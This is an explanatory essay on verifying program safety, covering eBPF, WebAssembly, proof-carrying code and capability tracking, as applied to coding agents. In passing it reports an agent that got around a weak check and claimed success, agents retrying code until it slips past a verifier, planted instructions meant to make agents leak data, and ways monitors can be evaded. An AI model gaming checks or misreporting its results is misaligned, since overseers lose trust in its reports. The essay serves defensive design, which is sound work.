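Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The same reasoning applies to what programs do to files. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete the invoice folder. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P in a simulation with no access to real files, then deletes the folder. The new program deletes the folder only if P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program.

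Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) gives a similar proof for viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Imagine a perfect virus detector, D, and a program that contains these instructions:

1. Ask D whether this program is a virus.
2. If D answers yes, do nothing.
3. If D answers no, infect other programs.

No detector can identify every virus without error. For any detector D, a programmer can write a program that runs D on itself and spreads only if D reports that it isn't a virus, so either answer is wrong. Watching behavior instead doesn't solve the problem. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits Cohen's definition of a virus, so "every use of a compiler is a potential viral attack". Whether the attack happens depends on the source code being compiled, so that code still has to be judged in advance.

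Both proofs assume that the checker must be right about every program. A conservative checker accepts a program only if it can show that the program is safe. It would refuse the program above, which would then have done nothing, so the checker would have blocked a harmless program but not let a virus through. Antivirus software sometimes blocks harmless programs and sometimes misses viruses, while a conservative checker without bugs makes only the first kind of mistake.

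### How Linux checks eBPF programs

Linux does this with eBPF programs, which run inside the kernel, where a mistake could crash the machine or expose its memory. Before the kernel runs one, its verifier examines the code. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* and eBPF Docs' *Verifier* describe roughly these steps:

1. Map the program's branches and reject any instruction that it can never reach.
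2. Follow the possible paths from the first instruction, recording whether each register (a small storage slot) holds a number or a memory address, and what range of values it could have.
3. Split the analysis at each branch. If a number is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, one path continues with 21 to 30 and the other with 10 to 20.
4. At each memory access, check that every possible address is one the program may use.
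5. At each call to a kernel function, check that this type of program may call it and that the inputs are valid.

The fourth step can refuse a program for leaving out a check. For example, the verifier refuses a program that looks up a table entry and uses the result without checking that the entry exists, even if the programmer knows that it is always there. The fifth step is a small allowlist of functions.

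The verifier rejects a program if checking it means examining more than a million instructions, counting an instruction each time it is examined. It accepts loops only if it can show that they end. eBPF programs therefore can't carry out every computation, so the second premise of the argument doesn't hold for them. These limits also make eBPF unsuitable for most of what a coding agent writes.

### A safe program that fails the check

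*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a harmless program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two records, one after the other, in an 800-byte block of memory. The first record is n bytes long, where n is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte n and is at most 800 − n bytes long.

| | Second record starts at | Its maximum length | Latest possible end |
|---|---|---|---|
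| What the program does | n | 800 − n | n + (800 − n) = 800 |
| What the verifier calculates | 0 to 800 | 0 to 800 | 800 + 800 = 1,600 |

If n is 300, the second record can be at most 500 bytes long and must end by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the start and the length separately, without recording that both depend on n. It combines the latest possible start with the greatest possible length, which can't occur together, and rejects the program.

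The programmer then has to find another way to write the same thing, often with little guidance. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 refusals and found that 47% returned only a generic error code (*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*).

An agent can keep trying variations of a program until one passes the verifier. If the verifier has no bugs, this is harmless, because any version that passes is safe by the verifier's rules. But *BeePL* (Priya, 2025) cites studies showing that the verifier accepts some unsafe programs, so an agent that tries enough variations might find one by accident.

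A program can also follow the kernel's rules and still be flawed. In *Heimdall* (2026), language models translated eBPF tools from C into Rust. Some translations passed the kernel's verifier but read more data than they should, as the original C tools did.

### WebAssembly's list of imports

WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that run in browsers and on servers, allows any computation but restricts access. The software that runs a WebAssembly program, called the host, handles it in three stages:

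1. Validation: the host checks that each instruction gets the right types of value and that jumps go only to permitted places in the code.
2. Linking: the program lists the outside functions it needs, and the host decides whether to supply them.
3. Execution: the host keeps the program within the memory assigned to it.

According to W3C's *WebAssembly Core Specification* (2024), a program has "no ambient access" to the computer. It can read a file or contact a server only through a function that the host supplies.

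The part of the invoice reader that reads dates could be a WebAssembly program with two imports, one to fetch an invoice's text and one to return a date. The administrator could approve any program that imports only those two functions, and all 40 builds would run without further approval. If planted instructions corrupted a build, it could return wrong dates, but it would have no function for contacting a stranger's server. It could also run forever, so the host would need a time limit.

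The protection depends on the functions the host supplies. If one of them can run any shell command it is given, the other restrictions hardly matter. The agent must also be unable to change the host. W3C warns that programs may be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from effects such as timing. Much existing software expects an ordinary operating system and would need changes to run this way.

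### Proof-carrying code

With eBPF, the recipient has to work out whether a program is safe. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, gave most of that work to the producer:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer compiles the program and writes a mathematical proof that it follows the policy.
3. The recipient works out from the compiled program exactly what the proof must show.
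4. The recipient checks that the proof shows it, then runs the program.

In their small example, a kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data value. A program may read both but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The submitted program has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it. Working backward through the instructions, the kernel finds that the proof must show:

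for every permitted starting state: the tag and data are readable, and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ data is writable)

The policy guarantees that the data is writable when the tag test passes, so the proof is short. If someone removes the instruction that tests the tag, the proof would have to show that the data is always writable, which doesn't follow from the policy. The old proof no longer matches the program, so the kernel rejects it.

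Proving that a program follows a policy can be hard, but checking the proof is easy. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds on one example. Necula contrasts proofs with signatures, which depend on the signer's authority. Even a trusted signer can make a mistake or act maliciously. If someone alters a program and its proof still passes the check, the altered program also follows the policy.

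If a rule requires a proof that a program follows the policy, the agent can satisfy the rule only by writing a program that follows it. The agent can even write the proof, as long as it can't change the policy or the checker. With most other allowlist rules, it is a problem if the agent can produce a file that satisfies the rule.

Researchers have since extended eBPF so that when the verifier can't show that a program is safe, the person loading it can supply a proof. For the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps, and the main one shows that n + (800 − n) = 800. According to Cai and colleagues, this approach has made it possible to load thousands of safe programs that the verifier had refused.

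### Agents that write proofs

Necula and Lee thought the difficulty of producing proofs was one of the most serious obstacles to using their method. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) likewise attributes the scarcity of verified software to handwritten proofs, and finds that ordinary coding agents can now write proofs better than earlier specialized systems. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that produced databases spread across several machines, with proofs of correctness, in hours instead of months.

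These proofs cover whether a program does its job as well as whether it stays within its permitted memory. They need a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications and proofs for 500 real software issues, then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of its fixes that passed every test were still wrong for some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised the share of issues it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit.

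Most of the faulty specifications left out part of what the program had to do. In one issue from the study, a plotting library cut off part of a chart. The correct specification requires the chart's frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one. If an agent left out the second requirement, a program that always drew an enormous frame would pass.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports similar failures in security software that agents wrote and proved correct. One encoder worked with only one set of parameters because nobody had specified the others. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

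One remedy is to set the specification before the agent starts and not let the agent change it. *LARK* (2026) does this for programs that run on graphics processors, so an agent's mistake can make a proof fail but can't change what is being proved. A person still has to get the specification right. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reduces that work in a project that uses many Claude Code agents to verify a small operating system. The proof checker confirms that the specifications of individual functions support one overall theorem, so people can concentrate on that theorem.

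### Bugs in the checker and around it

The proof checker must also be correct. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an earlier eBPF proof checker, written in about 5,000 lines of C. It accepted some steps without checking them, and they showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof of its own correctness and is 1.3 times as fast. It still relies on the C compiler and on the part of the eBPF verifier that sets what each proof must show.

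Keel's proof uses Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Lean has also had bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in which Lean's ordinary evaluation and its compiled code gave different answers. That contradiction was enough to "prove" anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. The false proof depended on trusting compiled code, which Lean listed as an extra assumption, so a rule that allowed only Lean's three standard assumptions would have rejected it.

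A correct proof covers only the code it is about. Ten agents wrote lean-zip, a compression library, and proved parts of it correct. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports over 105 million test runs of the library by another agent. The tests found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they showed that a 156-byte file could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had proved correct. They also exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program uses.

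### Code that declares what it can access

A programming language can also track what each piece of code can access, so nobody has to write a full specification. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write short programs in a restricted form of Scala instead of issuing commands directly. To use a folder or the network, a program needs a value called a capability, and the compiler tracks which functions hold which capabilities.

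Confidential files arrive in a wrapper, and only functions with no capabilities can process the contents. Such a function can summarize a confidential invoice, but it can't send the text anywhere, and the summary stays in a wrapper too. If the agent writes a function that tries to send the text, the compiler rejects the program before it runs.

The researchers tested this with planted instructions and with users who asked for secrets directly:

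| Model | Trials with no leak, using the wrapper | Trials with no leak, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 |

The restrictions did little harm to task performance. MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% of a set of real software issues with them and 43.3% without. All three models tested on customer-service tasks did slightly better with the restrictions.

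The main limitation for a coding agent is that the compiler can't check outside programs. Once the agent starts a Python test or a C compiler, the only protection left is a list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical. The method therefore suits an agent that processes confidential documents better than one that mainly compiles and tests other software.

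### What a monitor can enforce

If nobody can check a program in advance, a monitor can watch it run and stop it before it breaks a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules this can enforce. A monitor sees only what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation happens at some definite step:

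| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the key folder | Yes | It can stop the attempt |
| Never send a message after reading a file | Yes | It only has to remember whether the program has read a file |
| Never reveal anything about the invoices | Not exactly | One run doesn't contain enough information |
| Always return an answer eventually | No | The program might still answer later |

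The third rule is the most important for an agent that handles private data. Suppose a program reads the invoices and then sends the number 3. This leaks information if 3 is the number of unpaid invoices, but not if the program would have sent 3 whatever the invoices contained. The message is the same in both cases, so the monitor can't distinguish them without information about what the program would have sent with different invoices.

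A monitor can instead enforce the stricter second rule, which prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. Compilers and proof checkers aren't subject to Schneider's limit because they can analyze all of a program's possible runs. The Scala compiler can therefore restrict where confidential text goes while still letting the program send other messages.

The monitor also has to be out of the program's reach, or the program could erase the record that it had read a file. And whoever writes the rule has to identify every way to send a message. For example, if the agent's program can write to a folder that a backup service copies to the internet, it can send a message by writing a file there.
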